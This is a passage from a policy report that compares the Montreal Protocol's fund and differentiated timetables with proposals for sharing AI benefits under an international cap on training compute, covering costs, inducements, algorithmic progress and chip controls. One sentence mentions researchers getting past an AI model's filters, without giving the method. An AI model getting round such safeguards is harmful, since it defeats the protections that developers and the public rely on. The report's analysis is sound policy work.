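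This is partly because the fund has not spent all the money it already had. It carried over $429 million from earlier years into the 2024 to 2026 period, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, called the underspending a missed opportunity in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). The underspending also gave donors an argument for paying less.

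### Kigali and its separate timetables

Many factories replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs too, but this time they did not give all developing countries the same terms.

| Group | Baseline years | First limit | Intermediate cuts | Final cut |
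|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | Several steps | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

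Developing countries could accept an earlier deadline in return for money. Donor governments and philanthropists offered $80 million to those that accepted the 2024 freeze, according to a US government statement reprinted by Imperial Valley News. India and nine other countries chose the later date.

The extra time went to governments that held out for it. Wealth does not explain the groups, since Qatar and Kuwait, among the richest countries in the world, have a freeze that starts four years after Chad's. All ten countries in the later group have very hot summers and heavy demand for air conditioning, but so do many countries that accepted a 2024 freeze.

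Developing countries' limits also depend on a baseline period that was still years away when they signed. A government that let HFC use rise during that period would get a higher limit for the next two decades. Each developing country may also add 65% of its baseline for HCFCs, the older chemicals that HFCs were replacing. These terms allowed for growth but weakened the reason to start cutting early.

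Even so, world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Use had been growing by 10% to 15% a year when the members signed. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reported. Qatar, Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were among those that had not. Members will treat non-ratifiers as outsiders for trade in HFCs, but only from 2033, so most countries joined long before any trade penalty could affect them.

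### Illegal production after 2012

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. In 2018 scientists reported in *Nature* that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A later study traced around half the increase to eastern China, where small factories were using the gas to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

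Donors were especially alarmed because they had already paid for an intended complete end to CFCs, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol*. China seemed generally willing to accept the scientists' findings. Its inspectors closed illegal plants, and emissions fell back within about two years of the report. The treaty's response worked fairly well once the problem was known, but nobody had noticed the problem for around six years.

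The fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three trial projects to improve regional air monitoring (Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*). But in Kigali, members could not agree on how countries would host new stations, or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, are higher than countries report. The Environmental Investigation Agency also notes that developing countries have produced more HCFCs than they consumed every year since 2014. Stockpiles, unreported use or smuggling could explain the difference.

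### Why the agreement worked

Few countries had to give up anything they could not replace. Makers of spray cans already had cheap alternatives to CFCs in 1987. Refrigeration was harder, and chemical companies developed some of the substitutes only after governments had set limits that guaranteed a market for them. The negotiators therefore needed only good reason to expect the remaining substitutes. The 1987 limits also left time to solve the difficult cases, because they began with a freeze at 1986 levels and reached a 50% cut only about nine years later.

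The companies that sold CFCs could also sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and announced its support for international limits a year before the treaty. Limits would raise the price of the CFCs it could still sell and create demand for its substitutes.

Industry support seems to have mattered again in 2022, when the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment. Some Republicans objected that it gave China a developing country's terms, much as senators had objected to the Kyoto climate treaty. But the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Chemistry Council supported the amendment, and the Senate settled for a largely symbolic statement that China is not a developing country (TRT World's *US ratifies Kigali deal to limit hydrofluorocarbons use*). This suggests that a treaty with different timetables for rich and poor countries can still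 win Senate approval if American firms expect to profit from it.

Because a few large companies made most CFCs, governments could begin with a short list of factories. They calculate consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which requires only factory and customs records. The chemicals also stay in the air for decades, so scientists can check the reported totals without anyone's permission. The small, hidden factories behind the illegal Chinese production were missing from the official records, but air measurements eventually exposed them.

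The effect of the trade bans is hard to separate from that of the money. India and China stayed out when the treaty had only the bans and joined once it had a fund, which suggests that the money was decisive for them. The bans probably did more to bring in countries that imported all their CFCs. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the fund and the rules on sharing technology, but warns against copying the treaty elsewhere.

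Rich countries agreed to pay largely because growth in India and China could have undone their own cuts. Haiti had no such leverage, but the London agreement covered every developing country below the 0.3 kg limit, so Haiti received the same extra ten years and the same right to apply to the fund.

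## Proposals for equity terms in an AI agreement

None of the four proposed caps on AI training includes a fund like the one that helped bring India and China into the Montreal Protocol. Most ideas about what developing countries could gain under a limit come from separate work on benefit-sharing, which means giving countries access to AI, compute, money or skills, either because it is fair or in return for accepting limits.

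### Five things an agreement could deliver

These benefits have different payers, and some are much easier to take back than others.

| What the country gets | Who pays | How easily it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing models | The model's owner, through lower prices, or a government that covers the bill | At once, if the owner closes the account |
| Shared compute | Governments, development banks or donors that buy or rent chips | At once if the chips are abroad, slowly if they are in the region |
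| Money | Taxpayers in rich countries, or AI companies through a share of profits | At the next budget |
| Technology and training | Companies that license their methods, universities and donors | Hardly at all once people have the skills, though they may emigrate |
| A vote on the rules | Nobody pays money, but the leading states lose some control | Only by changing the agreement |

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, published by the research group GovAI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) examine all of these except the vote, which they treat as part of AI governance more broadly. They find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign-policy interests of the leading states. A donor that wants growth might start with electricity and internet connections, while self-determination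 requires chips and engineers. A leading state that wants influence has reason to prefer benefits it can withdraw, and Dennis and colleagues warn that it could use them to pressure recipient countries.

Permission to use existing models is a weak offer, because people in most countries already have it. In January 2025, OpenAI refused service to only seven UN member states. A treaty could add lower prices and guaranteed continued access.

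Price matters to heavy users. Dennis and colleagues calculate that sending a million tokens a month to a leading model, and getting a million back, cost about $18 in early 2025, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as streaming services do, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

Shared compute is more flexible, since a country can use it to train, adapt or run models. But it is of little use without skilled people, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. Customers also need to be online, and in 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were.

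Some proposals would share money, which recipients could spend on whatever they need most. Under one of these, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to share any enormous future profits before earning them, when the promise costs them little. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and left the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, but their record on aid is poor. Only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

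### Two plans from 2023

Researchers were considering institutions for sharing AI before any government had proposed a fund. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people underserved by the market. Member states and development programmes would pool resources to fund it, and local businesses, charities and governments would help it identify people's needs. A more speculative purpose was to give states a legitimate way to use powerful AI, which might reduce competition between them.

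*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty that would make a multinational consortium the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits equitably among themselves, so a country would have to accept the ban to receive anything. The consortium would choose researchers for their expertise and to ensure international representation, but they would also have to pass security checks. If the leading states controlled those checks, they could keep out researchers from countries they distrusted.

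Neither the Collaborative nor the consortium exists, and only the consortium depends on a limit on AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe another scheme that combines rewards with penalties. An international body would certify states that follow safety rules, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans worked in much the same way.

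### Borrowings from climate law

In July 2026 two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports that they also want a global public compute facility, with a central hub coordinating research centres that scientists from developing countries could use.

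The two networks argue that AI depends on the South's minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour, and that the people who supply these have little power over the industry and gain little from it. Payment would then be a fairer price for things the AI industry already uses. In climate law, by contrast, rich countries owe more partly because they caused more of the damage. On the networks' reasoning, payment would be owed even if AI never harmed anyone, and Chile or Congo could claim it for their minerals without having any AI industry to restrict.

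The networks want a global moratorium on the sale and use of systems that put human rights at high risk, such as remote face recognition and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They do not apply the principle to a cap on training, and they do not mention letting poor countries join the moratorium later. A grace period for spyware would be hard to defend.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement as models. The organisation is based in China, and the report's two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge. The passage on climate mainly recommends copying the way scientists assess the evidence for governments, and the UN's AI panel already does something similar. The passage does not discuss lighter duties for poor countries.

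UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposed something more practical in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, an AI centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help when they ask for it. An AI version could advise a health ministry on which model to buy, or help a university adapt one to a local language. The centre would be cheap and could open without a treaty. But advice would not get a country chips if it lacked a licence for them, and a centre without its own funding would depend on donors.

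Technology transfer can also come with terms that defeat its purpose. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries earn credits for emission cuts in poor ones. Dennis and colleagues note that many transfers under it had restrictive patent clauses, which made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology. An AI company could impose a similar restriction by giving a country its model on condition that nobody there uses it to train a competing model.

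### How far the Global Fund for AI has got

A UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund for AI in 2024. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the fund would collect public and private donations and "put a floor under the AI divide". In July 2025 the United Nations published a report on voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several, including bonds that donors would repay later, cancelling debts if the debtor spends the money on AI, and contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges.

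Secretary-General Guterres set the fund's $3 billion target in February 2026. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he says this is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The money would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and support for local AI industries. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in mid-July he promised to present recommendations for the fund soon. On 23 November, WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) still described the fund as a proposal.

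The published accounts of these speeches mention no pledge from any government or company toward the fund's $3 billion target. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* notes, and the fund will then lose its most prominent advocate.

A related network of AI training and research centres has made more progress, with 27 centres in five regions by November. Governments can nominate an existing centre, which is much easier than finding new money. At the November summit in Barbados, participants proposed regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, companies and philanthropists would create the pools together, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

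The Cali Fund, a recent biodiversity fund, shows the risk of relying on voluntary payments. Governments created it to collect 1% of profits or 0.1% of turnover from companies that profit from genetic data found in nature, but the companies may refuse to pay. The fund was supposed to raise billions of dollars but had collected $7,085 by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty* (2026). The AI fund could do better if a few governments decided to pay for it, but no government or company has yet agreed to pay a share.

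### Fairness, compensation and inducement

A fund also needs a rule for who receives the money, and the right rule depends on why donors are paying. They might pay because everyone deserves some benefit from AI, because limits on AI make a country poorer, or because they need a country to sign the agreement.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, make the case from fairness. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and support this with five arguments:

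- Human rights include access to essentials such as food and health care, which technology can help provide.
- People who can do a great deal of good for others have reason to do it.
- Nobody chooses the country of their birth.
- New inventions build on knowledge that people all over the world have created.
- Global economic rules have helped to produce today's inequality.

They admit that the human rights argument supports only a limited claim, because it loses force once people's basic needs are met. They also doubt that meeting those needs usually requires AI today. By this argument, the money should go to the poorest people, whether or not their governments sign an agreement. About one in ten people worldwide lives on less than $3 a day, so $3 billion split equally among them would give each less than $4.

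The argument from rights can rest on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Latin American delegates championed the article in 1948. The United States voted for the declaration, although it later denied that development is a right. The declaration is not a binding treaty and does not specify how large a share anyone is owed.

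*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds a different fairness argument, that people who share the risk of AI should also share the gains. This would entitle a Norwegian to as much as a Chadian. The paper also notes that many agreements are simply deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which it describes crudely as payment for genetic resources.

Compensation could become very expensive. If better AI would add only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and a cap delayed it by five years, later income would be about 0.5% lower than without the cap. For India, with an economy of roughly $4 trillion, that is $20 billion a year, nearly seven times the Global Fund's entire target. If AI would add a full percentage point, India could claim about $190 billion a year. Donors could answer that the cap also makes India safer, but nobody can say by how much.

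The ozone fund avoided such claims by paying for factories' extra costs and not for lost growth. An AI fund could likewise pay for inspections and cancelled projects. The investor Hemant Mohapatra priced one kind of model at $500 million to $600 million. If a cap forced India to give up a model of that kind, its claim could not exceed that amount, and could be much smaller if work had barely begun.

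Strict compensation would also give the largest claims to American and Chinese companies, because they would lose the most from a worldwide cap. To send the money to developing countries, negotiators would have to limit eligibility by a measure such as national income or computing power per person.

An inducement only has to make joining better than staying out. How large it must be depends on what a country could do by itself and how harshly members treat outsiders. Under the 2025 treaty draft, non-members could not buy chips, so many countries would need only a small inducement to sign. The United Arab Emirates might want guaranteed chip deliveries more than money.

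| Reason for paying | Chad | India | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, based on poverty | A large amount per person | A large total, because it has many poor people | Nothing |
| Compensation for what a cap prevents | Little at first | Possibly the largest sum | A large amount per person |
| Inducement to join | Almost nothing | A large offer, perhaps including a vote | A large offer, mainly of chips |

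Paying for signatures can also encourage threats. A government might announce a huge training project in the hope of being paid to cancel it. Setting payments by a published rule for all countries below some income level would reduce this temptation, although some of the money would go to countries that would have signed for nothing.

### A design for a country without a large data centre

Suppose a country of 20 million people, about as many as Chad, signs a cap like the one in the 2025 draft. It has no large data centre and no plan to train a frontier model. The following package would cost $13.2 million a year, or 66 cents per person:

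| Benefit | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model for 20,000 nurses, teachers and officials | 20,000 × $18 × 12 months | $4.3 million |
| 100 H100s in a regional data centre | 100 × 8,760 hours × $7.32 | $6.4 million |
| Training for 50 engineers | 50 × $30,000 (assumed) | $1.5 million |
| An agency to register chips and work with inspectors | Assumed | $1.0 million |

The first line uses the token price from early 2025, and the second uses the average world rental price from May 2026. At the African rental price, the chips would cost $11.9 million and the package $18.7 million. A regional centre with its own chips might be cheaper over several years if it had reliable electricity.

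A hundred H100s could complete a 10^23 FLOP training run in 29 days, which would be enough compute to build a useful model in the country's own languages. They might also be able to run a copy of Kimi K3, for which Mozilla recommends at least 64 chips. If the American or Chinese supplier of the main model cut off the nurses, they would still have a slower and weaker substitute.

The terms of payment would matter as much as the amount. Donors would pay fixed shares based on national income, as they do for the ozone fund, and would deliver the first year's money before inspections began. The model's supplier would have to give six months' notice before ending the service, except in an emergency. Inspectors from the region could approve training runs up to 10^23 FLOP, so the country would not have to ask the United States and China each time. The country would also share a seat on the governing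 council with its neighbours.

If the donors stopped paying, the country would still have to register its chips, because a hidden cluster could endanger everyone. But the council could not punish the country for closing an inspection agency it could no longer afford.

Fifty countries of this size would need $660 million a year, so $3 billion would last about four and a half years, slightly less than the five-year cap that Finke proposes. The package would improve some public services and help local developers get started, but it would not make up for a medicine that a more advanced model might have helped to find. If half the clinics had no internet connection, the country should also be free to spend the model money on connecting them.

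### What developing countries can offer or withhold

Whether anyone offers such a package depends partly on what these countries can give in return. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether AI causes a global catastrophe. It cites data centres, the labour used in training, developers who adapt open models, and these countries' role in making international rules.

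Data-centre sites are the strongest of these sources of leverage today. If developers train powerful models in a country, its laws and inspectors matter to everyone. Chinese developers rent chips in Southeast Asia, so Malaysia's cooperation would be important to any cap. American companies, though, have more sites to choose from at home. India had built 18 public supercomputers by 2023, but training a frontier model takes far larger machines, and countries that own no chips cannot use the threat of training one as leverage.

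Labour gives developing countries less leverage. After a model's main training, developers often pay people to compare its answers, then train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Much of this work takes place in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. Abungu and colleagues make clear that their argument depends on developers continuing to need this work. Companies now also train models on tasks that software can check, and they could move the remaining work elsewhere if one country restricted it. An agreement among several of these countries on minimum pay would be more realistic than a strike against frontier AI.

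Minerals have a similar weakness as a bargaining tool. Indonesia and Congo have large deposits of minerals that the electronics industry uses, but China refines much of the world's supply. An exporter that stopped selling ore would lose income immediately, and China might gain influence from the shortage because it has stocks and refineries.

Their large markets give India and Brazil more bargaining power. In a video message to the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before selling their products. According to dpa-AFX, 18 heads of state or government and 11 leaders of the AI industry had signed the principles. India could set its own conditions, such as notice before a service ends, for companies that want access to its hundreds of millions of internet users. It would have to be willing to go without the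 service if a company refused, and Chinese open-weight models make that willingness more credible.

Competition between the United States and China helps countries that both want as customers or partners. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe that this rivalry already influences who benefits from AI. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, announced by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. But if the United States and China made an agreement, they would no longer need to outbid each other for Kenya's support.

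The G77 has more than 130 of the UN's 193 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly if its members agree. They could use that majority to demand a fund or condemn a treaty that gives them no vote, but not to force the United States to pay. Their votes would be more useful if the leading states wanted a UN body to run the agreement, and almost no use under the 2025 draft, which lets the United States and China run it by themselves.

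A refusal to sign could become more powerful if cheaper training makes more countries' cooperation necessary. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. They compare this with earlier disputes in which developing countries argued that a low-carbon economy would hold back growth, or that public health mattered more than drug patents. Many governments sharing such an argument could change the terms of an agreement even if none of them has a large data centre.

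Chad would gain most from bargaining as part of such a group. India or Brazil could insist on a general rule that also covers poorer countries, but they might instead accept chips for themselves and leave the rest of the group with nothing.

### Does sharing AI spread the danger?

Sharing could undermine the safety an agreement is meant to provide. If more people have access to powerful AI, more of them might use it to attack computers or develop a biological weapon. Dennis and colleagues also worry that new developers would put pressure on existing ones to skip safety tests. In some models of competition, sharing technology brings a country close enough to the leaders that it decides to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Dennis and colleagues think the harm from some forms of sharing could outweigh the benefits.

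The danger depends on what donors share. Electricity for clinics and a vote on the rules do not help anyone build a weapon. A filtered model for nurses adds little risk if anyone can already pay to use it. Sharing the weights of a model more capable than any already public would be much more dangerous, because nobody could take them back.

The usual answer is to offer the model only through its owner's API, so the owner can block certain requests and limit how customers modify the model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also check whether a customer is training a high-risk model. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take ten months on 100 H100s, giving inspectors plenty of time to notice it.

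This kind of supervision can fail, as it did when the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters. But hosted access is still safer than open weights because Anthropic could add a new filter for all users, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model.

Sharing some AI capabilities could make everyone safer. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent collisions, because debris from one accident can hit anyone's satellites. Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries could share defensive AI for similar reasons. A national cybersecurity team in Kenya could use an unfiltered model under supervision to repair the software of local banks and hospitals. The team could also use the model to attack other systems, so the supplier would need to vet the team's members and record what they do.

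The supplier would then see the weaknesses of Kenyan banks, and a supplier to a health service might see patients' records. The supplier could also cut off access whenever its own government ordered it to. A treaty could let the supplier suspend access for two weeks in an emergency and require a council of donors and recipients to approve any longer suspension. This would work only if the United States and China promised not to overrule the council with their own export laws, and even then either could later leave the treaty.

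A local open-weight model would protect the country against that, but it would add some safety risk. The added risk is small today because the weights are already public. If a future open-weight model could help a small group create a pandemic, the supervisors would want to remove it from the regional data centre, and the country would lose its substitute.

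## Where the environmental comparisons fail

The Montreal Protocol could give India ten extra years because damage to the ozone layer adds up slowly. A tonne of CFCs from an Indian factory did as much harm as a tonne from a German one, so negotiators could set a total and bargain over each country's share of it. Carbon dioxide is much the same. AI differs from both in this and several other ways, which affects how many of the environmental terms could carry over.

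### One dangerous system

Supporters of a training cap mainly fear a single catastrophic system. If they are right, there is no shared total to divide among countries. A hundred countries could train up to the cap in relative safety, but one country training far above it would endanger all the others.

A dangerous model would also be harder to get rid of than a polluting factory. Barnett points out that a government could delete such a model and still be unable to prove to other states that no copy was left. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so one exempt country could supply copies to the whole world.

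An exemption would also attract foreign companies. If India could train models above the cap until 2037 and the United States could not, American developers could rent data centres in India and train those models there.

### What ten years would do to a limit

A grace period for training would become more dangerous every year, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that this requirement falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets a fall of about 2.5-fold a year, but it gives most weight to the compute needed to run models, so its figure is only a conservative proxy for training.

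The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column assumes 16 H100s, the largest group of chips the 2025 treaty draft would leave unmonitored, running at 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly fall | Compute needed after 5 years | Compute needed after 10 years | Training time on 16 H100s after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
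| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^21 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP | 2 seconds |

At the 2.5-fold rate, the requirement falls about 10,000-fold in ten years. A training run that now occupies 30,000 chips for three months would then take two servers less than three weeks. If a country's treaty exemption stayed at 10^26 FLOP, in the tenth year it could build a model that would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, so the exemption would in effect have grown 10,000-fold.

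The bottom row cannot be right. With 10^16 FLOP, a model with 8 billion weights could train on only about 200,000 tokens, roughly one long novel, which is too little to teach it medicine and programming. Progress would have to fall below Ho's rate well before then. Even the middle row extrapolates from a few years of data to a decade.

A cap on the size of training runs might itself slow the fall in the computing power needed for a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes in method could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs grow. If runs stopped growing, some of the gains might stop too. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two well-known models and found that developers could have made half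 of them with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. An exempt country could also keep enlarging its training runs, and the methods it developed could spread.

A ten-year grace period for training would therefore defeat a cap meant to prevent a single dangerous system. Two years would be less risky, but at the two main rates the requirement would still fall by a factor of 6 to 100.

Supporters of differentiated responsibility can give up this exemption and keep much of the rest of the principle. The ceiling on training can be the same for every country while payments, votes and deadlines for other duties differ. The campaign against smallpox worked roughly this way. Every country had to reach zero cases, because an outbreak in one could spread to others, but poor countries received vaccine and expert help.

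Extra time to register chips is an example. The 2025 draft gives every government 120 days. A country with only 100 H100s could safely take eight months, because those chips would need almost ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP. A country with 10,000 could reach it in three days and should get no extension. But inspectors would first have to know roughly how many chips a country has, and Malaysia's government does not even know who is importing them.

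This reply works, but developing countries would lose the term they valued most in the ozone treaty, permission to continue the restricted activity. The case for refusing that permission also depends on which AI risk people fear most. If it is fraud or job losses, the harm does add up across many systems, and countries could sensibly divide it into shares.

### A debt for harm that has not happened

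Scientists can measure how much the climate has warmed and estimate how much each country contributed. Past AI training has done no comparable harm to Chad. If what a country owes depends on the harm it has contributed to, the United States and China owe Chad little for AI training so far.

A duty to help based on capacity does not depend on past harm. The World Internet Conference, for example, ties countries' duties on AI to their level of development and their capacity. A country with 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters has the capacity to help others, whether or not its companies have caused harm.

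One can also argue for payment based on risk. A company that stores explosives next to a village owes the villagers protection before anything explodes. If frontier training puts people in Chad at risk without their agreement, its developers may owe them something similar. These developers cannot plead ignorance, as people sometimes do on behalf of nineteenth-century factory owners. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 10% to 25%.

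However, this argument supports payments during a race better than payments under the agreement that ends it, because the leading countries stop adding to the risk once they accept a cap. The models they already have are a better reason for payments under the agreement. Under the 2025 draft, the leaders would keep profiting from training that they did before the limit and that no other country could now repeat, just as rich countries keep the gains from old emissions after they cut new ones.

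### Nothing to switch to

A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold. A cap on training compute allows no similar substitute, because it is meant to prevent developers from building AI systems above a certain level of ability. If developers found a way to reach that level with less compute, the authorities would have to lower the cap.

The ozone fund's method of paying a factory's extra costs does not transfer well to frontier AI, because nobody can calculate the cost of switching from a model that does not exist and whose abilities are unknown.

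Specialised AI could fill part of the gap. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot plan an attack on a computer network. Research on such systems would stay legal under the 2025 draft, so a malaria laboratory might lose less than a company that wants a general assistant.

Finke adds that better data and methods would keep improving AI even under a compute limit. This is only partly reassuring, because the improvements that produce a better AI tutor for a school in Lagos may also produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research behind such improvements for this reason.

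Environmental agreements have also made exceptions for uses that had no ready substitute. The ozone treaty's members let makers of asthma inhalers use CFCs for years after the general deadline. Members of an AI agreement could similarly approve a single training run above the limit for a medical purpose, keep the model in one guarded site and share its results with every country. The inhaler exemption was safe because a few thousand tonnes of CFCs could do only limited damage. An AI exemption would be safe only if members could reliably test and contain the model, and if they could do that, they might not need the limit.

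### Power as well as goods

Carbon dioxide is an unwanted byproduct, so India can accept a climate target and still hope for as much electricity as Germany has, if it can generate that electricity cleanly. But a capable AI model is itself the thing people want, and it gives a government advantages in espionage, war and trade. If a cap on AI took effect, the countries with the best models and most of the chips would still have them.

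In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

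Supporters of a cap can reply that the lead it would freeze may grow without it, and that a country that won a race to superintelligence could perhaps dictate terms to everybody else.

Brazil could agree that a cap is better than a race and still object to the terms, asking for cheap, guaranteed use of the models that the leaders keep. A cap would protect the leaders too from losing the race, so they would have their own reason to pay for it.

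### Evidence that a poor country can check

British scientists in Antarctica reported the ozone hole in 1985, and other countries could confirm it with their own instruments. Nobody can measure the danger of an unbuilt AI system in this way. Supporters of a cap cite probabilities based on expert opinion, and Scholefield and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how soon it might happen.

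Tests on existing models are of limited help. Scholefield and colleagues describe these tests as immature, because rewording the questions can greatly change a model's score. They also relay the point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. The most capable models are closed, so a university in Nairobi would need a company's permission to test them fully.

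Governments have made environmental agreements despite uncertainty. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before scientists published the measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs. In the 1992 climate convention, they explicitly rejected lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delaying action. If governments wait until they can measure an AI catastrophe, the evidence might also come too late to be useful.

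These are good reasons to act before the proof is complete, but governments in 1987 already had observations of the ozone hole. Finke assumes that the countries signing an AI agreement would consider the danger comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that disagrees could reasonably want a cap that ends sooner, more money for joining, and places for its own scientists on the teams that test the models.

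### Consent that suppliers do not yet need

Germany could not stop Indian factories from making CFCs, so it had to offer India something. AI chips are different, because a few supplier countries can block their sale. Scher and colleagues would also use economic sanctions to bring in reluctant states where necessary.

Developing countries' best argument for a say in AI rules is therefore practical. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest reason to involve more countries may be that the rules have to be global to work, as they do for climate change and pandemics.

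Control of the chip supply may also be temporary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined 20 ways of monitoring or limiting AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Controls built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. During those five and a half to eight years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 150-fold to 1,500-fold at the cautious rate. By then, dangerous training might be possible with old chips that no supplier could recall.

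The leading countries therefore have a good reason to offer fair terms before they have to. But a government that thinks only about the next few years may decide to do without Chad's consent.

### Rules against a rival

The principle of differentiated responsibility in environmental agreements assumes that all countries share a duty, but export controls create no shared duty. The United States restricts chip exports partly to slow China's AI development, while American companies can train models of any size.

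The World Internet Conference complains that some countries use export controls and technological blockades to gain strategic advantage. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, Chinese companies with an interest in looser American rules, and China has since drafted controls of its own. But the complaint has some basis, because the Biden administration also had commercial motives.

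A rule can be justified even if its supporters have mixed motives. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, but the limits still helped protect the ozone layer. If restricting access to chips kept a government from engineering a deadly disease, it would protect people in Chad as well as in the United States.

A fairer test is whether the country that makes a rule accepts the same limit at home, as members of the Montreal Protocol did. The American chip rule of November 2026 fails this test, so the United States cannot justify it by comparison with the ozone treaty. The comparison is also weak for Brazil, which cannot ask for a lighter share of a duty that does not exist. Brazil has a better precedent in the 1972 Stockholm principle that one state's policies should not damage poorer countries' chances of development.

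### The nuclear bargain and India

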